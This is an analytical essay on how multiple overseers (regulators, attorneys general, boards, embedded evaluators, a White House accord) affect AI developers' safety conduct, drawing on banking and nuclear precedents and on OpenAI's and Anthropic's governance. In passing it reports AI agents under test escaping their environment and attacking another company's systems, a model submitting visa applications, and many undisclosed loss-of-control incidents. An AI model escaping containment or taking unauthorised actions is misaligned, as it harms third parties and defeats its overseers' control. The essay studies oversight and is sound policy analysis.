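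Agarwal and colleagues found more new and relocated banks in states with more lenient examiners. This is consistent with banks choosing lenient regulators, though new banks might also go to fast-growing states that happen to be lenient. Many banks keep their national charters even though this means facing a strict regulator all the time, presumably because the charters have other benefits, such as not having to deal with a different regulator in each state.

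Even a bank that doesn't switch regulators can benefit when its regulators disagree. The savings bank Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets when it collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators put much of the blame on late action by the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC, which had disagreed about how to treat the bank.

In 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compares banks that lent to the same firm and finds that those under the central supervisor had to hold more capital against the loan. National supervisors had been favoring their biggest banks. The central supervisor was more distant, which made it harder to influence but also meant it knew less. After the change, the large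 banks' own risk models became less informative, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that national authorities still supervised.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended preset triggers for Europe that would let the distant supervisor step in automatically, especially in bad times and at the largest banks. A similar rule for AI might let a national regulator take over an inquiry whenever a model passes a set level of capability, without waiting for a local regulator to ask.

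### Many committees and one President

Bank examiners can each downgrade a bank without the other's consent, but congressional committees usually need one another's support because changing an agency's policy may take a new law. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014), a survey of federal executives, suggests that having more committees oversee an agency weakens Congress relative to the White House. The researchers contacted 6,690 officials who ran programs in 2007 and 2008, and about a third replied. Each official rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over their agency's policy, and estimated how many committees actively oversaw the agency.

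The balance of influence shifted toward the President by nearly a third of a standard deviation between agencies with one or two committees and agencies with three or four. Going from no active committees to nine or more was equivalent to Congress's influence falling from "a good bit" to "some" while the President's stayed the same. The effect was weaker, but still visible, among officials within a single agency.

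Clinton and colleagues considered whether the causation ran the other way, with more committees getting involved where the President was already strong. They found little sign of this, and the rules that assign committees their subjects rarely change in the short run. They also tried to separate two explanations for the loss of influence. Committees might want different things, or they might agree but still find it slow and difficult to act together. Using data on 30 agencies, they estimated how far apart the committees' views were and found that this made no clear difference, while the number of committees did. This is tentative evidence that overseers can hinder one another even when they agree.

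The study measures what officials believed, in a period when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was President.

After the attacks of September 2001, a national commission asked for one committee in each chamber to oversee homeland security, but Congress ended up with 108 committees and subcommittees doing so. Clinton and colleagues think Congress keeps this system because a seat on one of these committees helps individual members win grants for their districts. AI developers could offer similar favors, such as a data center in one state and a training program for schools in another, without slowing any release.

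### Nuclear plants and their private inspector

Nuclear power shows how two very different overseers can support each other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, licenses American plants and can fine them or shut them down. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran the plants created their own inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit and grade each plant about every two years. A poor grade can raise the owner's insurance costs. INPO does not publish the grades, but the industry's chief executives learn them at a private meeting.

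Joseph Rees described the arrangement in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could finish them all. Even so, peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but management paid little attention until March 1987, when the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing report to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

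The combination can still fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The damage had been building for years under both overseers. The federal regulator had let the plant postpone an inspection, and its inspector general later concluded that a desire to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision. The regulator had ample powers but, like the state bank examiners, worried about the economic cost of using them.

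AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. Power companies lost little by showing each other their methods because they mostly did not compete for the same customers, whereas AI developers compete for customers, researchers and investors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also points out that developers who share safety information directly risk breaking competition law, so a third party would have to handle the exchange. Still, AI developers have some of the same common interest in preventing accidents, because a serious one could bring new rules for all of them.

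### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It set no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to do the following:

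- by 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

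The accord adds an auditor and a board committee to each company's overseers, but the company hires the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested the effect of this arrangement in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, with spot checks on their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The White House could likewise assign auditors to the six companies from an approved list.

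A voluntary accord can still have some force when a President backs it. The task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as considering whether to make the accord binding. But at the accord's launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

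The government's own technical experts may also be less independent than they appear. In the fall of 2026, the administration asked officials at the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and testing to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). If the White House can direct both the center and the task force, a developer only has to satisfy the White House to satisfy both.

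### State laws and the attempt to override them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects some whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little to a company that raised $81 billion on the stock market. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Neither law requires developers to get a state's approval before a release.

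Developers and many federal politicians want one national rule instead, which would override, or *pre-empt*, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the dispute has also continued in Congress.

Anthropic drafted its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that outside evaluators would not need a license under the draft. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said that the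 wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

Overriding SB 53 now would remove an overseer that can act alone and leave developers with auditors they choose themselves, because the alternative in December 2026 is a voluntary accord. The case for pre-emption is still reasonable. Fifty sets of rules could tie up safety staff in paperwork, and a state may have no one who can judge a test for biological weapons risk. A strong federal regulator might well do better than several weak state ones, as federal bank examiners did.

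In banking the federal government was the stricter overseer, while in AI some states have gone further. The bank study can explain both, since examiners were soft when strictness would hurt an economy they cared about. The federal government worries about losing a race with China, which may soften its oversight of AI much as unemployment softened the state examiners. California has similar worries because it is home to several leading developers. In 2024 its governor vetoed an AI safety bill after heavy industry lobbying, and SB 53 was the milder replacement.

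### Europe's rules

The European Union has stronger powers than either American state. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable models have to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also order a model off the European market.

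Developers have some choice about how they show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a code of practice that the Commission approved in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the law.

The Act mainly covers models that a developer offers in Europe, so it can miss a model that a company in San Francisco uses only for its own research. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Two regulators see more than one would here because their rules cover different stages of a model's life. The benefit would be larger if the regulators could compare what a developer had told each of them.

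### Evaluators inside the developers

Some outside evaluators now see more than any regulator does. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

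In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

The right to publish is important because these evaluators, like other monitors, cannot stop a release. Delaying publication weakens that right. If METR found a serious problem a week before a launch and agreed to OpenAI's request to wait a month before publishing, the model would be on sale before outsiders knew. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to agree.

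The comparison with bank examiners also fails in a crucial respect, because a bank cannot choose its resident examiners or end their visit, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators. INPO's inspectors may be a closer comparison, since they also came by arrangement with the industry. At Peach Bottom, they needed a regulator to get their warnings acted on.

METR works inside both companies, so its staff can notice when one skips a test the other considers essential. But if METR's methods miss a kind of problem, they miss it at both companies. OpenAI's use of four groups offers some protection against this, provided the groups test for different things and their agreed scopes leave no gaps.

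### When the government wants fewer limits

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept fewer limits on how the military could use its models, although supporters of more oversight often assume that a public overseer will add caution. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply the models, and it refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

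Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military supply chain. The label also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

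The Pentagon had a serious argument, since elected officials, unlike a private company's managers, answer to voters for how the country fights. Someone who worries about guardians with no principals might not want Anthropic's chief executive to decide which weapons the military can have. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do in surveillance. Management may have been better placed than the customer to make that safety judgment.

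Whichever side was right, the government was a powerful principal that wanted less restraint. As a customer it could cancel contracts, and as an authority it could hurt the company's other business. These roles also overlap in individuals such as Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and is now a vice chair of the White House task force that oversees the safety accord. In the worked example, adding a principal increased safety effort because that principal valued safety. Adding a government that values speed or military advantage more than safety would reduce that effort.

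The pressure extends beyond weapons. In May 2026 Trump called off signing an order on voluntary reviews of new models because he disliked the text. He told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He later signed a version without a ceremony.

The strongest reason to want several public overseers that do not answer to one another is that if one wants fewer limits, the others can still enforce theirs. The White House cannot order California's attorney general to drop a case or the European Commission to ignore a dangerous model. But several governments can also all push a firm in the wrong direction, for example if each wants its own military to have the best models.

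### Where developers can choose

| Overseer | Can the developer avoid it? | What it can do without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the White House accord | It picks the auditor, and the accord is voluntary | Examine and report |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, since access depends on an agreement | Publish, subject to redactions |
| California's attorney general | Hardly, without giving up a huge market | Sue for penalties |
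| European Commission | Only by keeping a model out of Europe | Demand information, fine, remove a model from the market |
| The Pentagon | It can refuse a contract, but may face retaliation | Cancel contracts, restrict suppliers |

A developer can most easily replace the overseers who see its work best, while those it cannot avoid rely largely on what it tells them. It could therefore have five overseers and still hide an important weakness from any that could act on it. Having those overseers share what they find would help more than adding a sixth. For instance, a law could require embedded evaluators to send serious findings directly to a regulator, unredacted, and forbid the developer from ending their access in response.

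Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Each developer could choose which one to join, if any, and those that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition might produce better tests than a single slow agency could, and Ball includes safeguards to keep the bodies from competing by being lenient. But Countrywide also chose among several overseers that the government had approved. The government would have to notice a lenient body before an accident exposed it, perhaps by having a second body recheck a random sample of its certificates.

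Developers can also choose their regulator by location, for example by moving their riskiest research to a country with few rules. Large data centers are slow to build, and skilled researchers may refuse to move, so relocating is harder for an AI developer than changing charters was for a bank. Threatening to relocate is much easier. Officials who want a developer's jobs and tax payments may soften a rule to keep it, even if it never seriously planned to leave.

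## What happened at OpenAI when its principals disagreed

OpenAI has answered to a nonprofit board, investors, employees and two state attorneys general. They have disagreed publicly about who should run OpenAI and for what purpose, so its record since 2023 is a good test of whether managers gain from divided oversight.

There are three likely explanations for what happened at OpenAI. Managers may have played the principals off against one another, getting their way because the principals could not agree to overrule them. One group of principals may have captured the others, who then stopped pressing their own aims. Or a principal acting for the public may have changed the company's conduct, in which case we would expect to find that OpenAI dropped something it had planned to do.

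### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still had full legal control of the business. The board's six members chose their own successors and included Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November 2023 the other four dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that investors also pressed the board hard, and that Altman was back four days after his dismissal. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

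| Party | Formal power in November 2023 | What it could do without formal power |
|---|---|---|
| The four directors | Dismiss the chief executive, choose new directors | Very little |
| Employees | None | Leave together |
| Microsoft | None over the board | Hire the staff, restrict computing power |
| Other investors | None over the board | Refuse to provide more money |
| Altman | One of six votes | Take much of the staff with him |

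The directors had the formal power to carry out the dismissal without any other principal's agreement, but they could not run an AI developer without its staff. The threat even persuaded one of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to sign the employees' letter.

Directors who cared only about the mission could still have had a good reason to give way. Suppose they valued OpenAI at 100 with its staff and a new chief executive, at 40 with its staff and Altman, and at −20 if the staff moved to Microsoft and did the same work outside the nonprofit's control. If *p* is the chance that the staff would leave, holding firm was worth 100 − 120*p*, so the directors should have given way once *p* passed 50 percent. If the staff had instead scattered, leaving OpenAI worth 0, the threshold would have been 60 percent. Microsoft's offer therefore made leaving more damaging to the mission. It also made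 the staff's threat to leave easier to believe, which probably mattered more.

### Why the directors acted

Fried and Reiter think the directors dismissed Altman at least partly because they believed OpenAI's safety mission required it. The new board commissioned an outside review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors, testified about this in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lopatto (2026), reporting from the courtroom, wrote that Toner attributed the dismissal to a pattern of behavior, including problems with "honesty and candor". Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things".

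These accounts can be reconciled. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a model is safe. A loss of trust could therefore have made the board fear for the mission even without a disagreement about a specific model.

If Toner is right, management had weakened the board's oversight well before the dismissal by telling it little. Critics of divided control warn about information being shared selectively, but this case involved a single board, so having fewer principals would not have prevented the problem.

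Capture explains Altman's return better than playing principals off against each other does. Employees and investors both wanted him back, so he did not need to exploit any disagreement between them. Because OpenAI depended on both groups, they were able to make the board's legal power useless, as Weiss's argument about startups would predict. Giving investors sole control would not have made Altman easier to dismiss, since they wanted him to stay.

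Fried and Reiter count the episode as their second case of "double trouble". The directors' dismissal of Altman nearly wiped out the investors and also seems to have set back the directors' own cause. Altman regained his job and his board seat, and the researchers who appeared most concerned about safety eventually left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

It is hard to blame the directors for all of those departures. Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, left in May 2024 and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), he said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time, so he might have left even if the board had never dismissed Altman.

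### A safety committee led by the chief executive

Later that May, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on important safety decisions. Altman led the committee for almost four months, even though it advised on his own decisions, which most needed checking.

Altman left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair, and the committee gained the authority to supervise safety tests and delay launches, as Fortune (2024) reported. The committee could now, in principle, stop a release without dismissing anyone. This power is much more practical than dismissal, which the directors used in 2023, because delaying a model for a month is less likely to make the whole staff threaten to quit.

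### How two attorneys general changed the plan

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the plan.

Because OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, two state officials could challenge this. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

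In 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan and agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The attorneys general had a reason to take credit, and other critics were pressing OpenAI at the same time. But OpenAI reversed itself on the point the attorneys general cared most about, and they could have gone to court if it had not. This is the best example in OpenAI's history of a public principal changing what management did.

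The attorneys general were in a strong position because OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. Tsebelis argued that vetoes protect the status quo, which here was nonprofit control. Once the restructuring was complete, in October 2025, the attorneys general could no longer withhold their approval and had to rely on meetings, advance notice and the threat of a lawsuit.

### What the memorandum contains

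The restructuring left the Foundation with about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft with about 27 percent. Employees and other investors own most of the rest. The Foundation also holds a special class of share, Class N, that lets it appoint every director of the company, while Microsoft appoints none. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still control the board.

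California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which the state agreed not to object. Delaware's terms are similar. Several of them give the Foundation or the state a real hold over the company:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider investors' returns at all.
- The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
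- The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see what its directors see.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a cut in its own power to appoint directors.

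The attorneys general preserved powers the committee already had. The memorandum refers back to a decision the nonprofit's board made on 15 September 2024, when control of the committee had just changed. California added a commitment to an outside party, which requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority and lets the state take a dispute to court.

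The Foundation has "sole" power to appoint directors, but its power to remove them is not described as sole, so the text does not rule out letting someone else remove directors too. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares. The state would usually get notice of this but would have to sue to stop it.

California was also looking after its economy. The memorandum describes OpenAI's thousands of jobs and its plans to hire more, and the first commitment is to keep both headquarters in the state. The California Attorney General celebrated that promise alongside the ones on safety in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Officials who want a company to stay may go easy on it, as state bank examiners did when unemployment was high. But California sued OpenAI a year later, so wanting to keep the company did not stop the state from acting.

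### One year later

Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance in early September, and other critics followed in October with *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). Both groups oppose the deal, but most of the facts they rely on are public and fairly simple.

| Commitment | Position in fall 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors | In force, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board |
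| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | In the company's charter, but OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions this covers |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The committee has asked for delays, and no outright halt is publicly known |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign in September of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
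| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its progress toward the mission | None by early September, though the first was not yet due |

Nine directors sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's, so they supervise themselves. On the Foundation's board, they are supposed to put the mission first and replace the company's directors if necessary. When they act for the company, they also have to consider its investors, except on safety and security.

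That exception helps only if everyone knows what it covers. Suppose management wants to start a large training run in March instead of May. The directors must ignore the money a delay would cost if this is a safety decision, but they may weigh it against the mission if it is a business decision. Management usually writes the proposal, so it can influence which rule applies by describing the run as routine. Ben & Jerry's had a similar problem with a license that was part of both the brand and the business.

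Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined Kolter as the second Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. He can attend that board's meetings but cannot vote. He and Kolter would need four more votes for a majority on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirement but not the intent behind it, and suggests the appointment was partly a publicity move after a summer of bad news.

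The critics' suspicion is reasonable, but the appointment also shows that the memorandum worked. In July OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Without the deadline, which was about seven weeks away when Christiano joined, OpenAI might have kept choosing people like them. The memorandum did not require the new director to know anything about AI safety, so the summer's events may explain why OpenAI picked someone who did.

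The missing staff may be a bigger weakness than the overlap. The part-time directors on the safety committee have to judge extremely complicated technology. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". But the memorandum gives the Foundation's board the final word if it and the company disagree about what resources it reasonably needs, so the Foundation probably has the power to insist on a staff of its own, even if it has not done so.

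This looks more like mild capture than like playing principals off against each other. Nobody has to deceive or divide the Foundation's directors if most of them already see decisions from the company's point of view.

### Has the safety committee stopped anything?

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee also delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

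OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release that management wanted.

The lack of pushback on delays could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays management does not mind. A veto makes little difference if its holder wants much the same things as management, and the committee's membership gives some reason to suspect that this is the case. The committee had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and Kolter was then the only Foundation director who was not also on the company's board. If the committee decided by majority, he needed the votes of at least two colleagues who served on both boards.

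It is also unclear whether OpenAI can release a model if the committee does nothing. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, a staff group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can step in, but the memorandum refers to an "approval right", which suggests that a release may also need the committee's consent. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract that defines the right.

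OpenAI's most visible slowdown seems to have come from management. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking capabilities, and it slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI also paused training for two weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. By the end of the month it had restarted its largest training run. No public account describes the committee taking part in these decisions, so they are evidence of management's caution, not of the committee's power.

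In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The committee's clearest power, to halt a release, would not have prevented this, because the danger came from experimental models that OpenAI had not released. The committee is also supposed to oversee safety during development, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told it about earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

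### Two sets of safety promises

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and Europe's code of practice. Not For Private Gain found it narrower than the Preparedness Framework in several ways.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
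| Testing by outsiders | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the narrower policy. When OpenAI follows the broader one, as it did with Astra, it does so mostly by choice or because its own safety committee insists.

The second policy shows how management can gain from having several principals. The state can enforce a modest promise, while the safety committee, which has no known staff of its own, has to oversee the ambitious one. The second policy isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, since any company would promise less when it can be fined for breaking a promise. If the state required OpenAI to publish and follow a single policy for all purposes, management would have less room to decide which principal can hold it to which promises, but OpenAI might then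 weaken the broader policy.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left and later started a rival AI company. His lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission to enrich insiders. He sought tens of billions of dollars, the reversal of the 2025 restructuring and the removal of both men from leadership, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI argued that he mainly wanted to weaken a competitor.

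The lawsuit did not change who controlled OpenAI. In November 2026, six months after the trial, Altman was still chief executive and the Foundation still controlled a for-profit company.

The trial did reveal a good deal about OpenAI's oversight that the public might not otherwise have learned, including the safety committee's two requests for delay and Taylor's view of the Foundation. In one day of testimony, a former safety employee, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and an expert on nonprofit governance all suggested to the jury that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission (Piedmont Exedra). During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labor, charitable and civic organizations cited evidence from it in asking California to revisit its agreement (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

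As a hostile litigant, Musk was a poor representative of the public, but his lawyers were thorough because they had strong reasons to look for embarrassing evidence. In Gailmard's model, overseers check more when they expect to benefit privately from what they find, and few people had more to gain from exposing OpenAI's failings than a competitor such as Musk.

### The attorneys general return

California announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also served a subpoena, a year after approving the company's restructuring. California sued two weeks later.

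OpenAI told California's investigators, who had a subpoena, about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but it had told customers and the public about only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Although some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, this is the best evidence that OpenAI has given different principals different information, as critics of divided control expect management to do.

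In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of responding to the subpoena with mostly public material and redacted messages. Under the memorandum, the attorney general's office was already entitled to timely information about OpenAI's operations before its regular meetings with senior managers. Either the state did not learn of the problem in those meetings or it did not act on what it heard.

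OpenAI disputes the state's account. A spokesman said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

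The lawsuit seeks up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of two defendants, the total would be at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the practices and change how it tests its models, which would matter more than the fines.

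OpenAI had begun to change its testing before California sued. Its August report on the incident described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The attorneys general may have encouraged these changes, since OpenAI knew they could investigate, but damage to its reputation and customers' fears would have been reason enough. A court order would be better evidence of their influence, particularly if it required something OpenAI had refused to do.

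California is suing the company and the Foundation, accusing both of endangering the public. A year earlier, it had relied on the Foundation to keep the company safe. The state is using unfair competition and public nuisance laws that do not depend on OpenAI's charitable origins, so a state could bring a similar case against an AI developer that had never had a nonprofit in charge.

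## Is divided control safer than one controller? Anthropic and its rivals

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general has the kind of authority over it that the attorneys general of California and Delaware have over OpenAI. Its founders instead built checks on management into the company's shares. Since listing on the stock market in November 2026, Anthropic has had five classes of shares, each with different powers. At Meta and xAI, by contrast, one person has the final say.

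### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before the listing, describes the five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9 percent of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
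| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1 percent of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

Shareholders vote on proposals and elect three of the seven directors, while the trust chooses the other four. In shareholder votes, the founders' single Class F share outweighs all the Class A shares combined, and selling more stock does not dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that, according to the prospectus, Class A holders will usually have no influence on the result. Founder control of this sort is common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. A trust that elects most of the board is much rarer.

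The founders can keep control after giving away most of their wealth. Each has pledged to donate 80 percent of their Anthropic stock, and the Class F share would keep its votes even if they donated 98 percent. Each founder had about 240 million Class A shares, worth around $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. After donating 80 percent, a founder would still have about $4 billion in stock, and so a lot to lose from a delayed launch.

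The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. By Fried and Reiter's definition, the founders, like the trustees, are mission guardians, because investors cannot remove them by an ordinary vote. But the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, while the founders own large stakes and several of them run the company.

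### The trust and the fourth director

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it promised in *The Long Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years. They have had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

In October 2026, the trust had one empty seat and four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. None of the four is an AI safety researcher. Paul Christiano, who now serves on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good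 governance body, "not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. They also wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but that seems to be true only in narrow cases, such as when Anthropic's safety policy requires the trust's approval.

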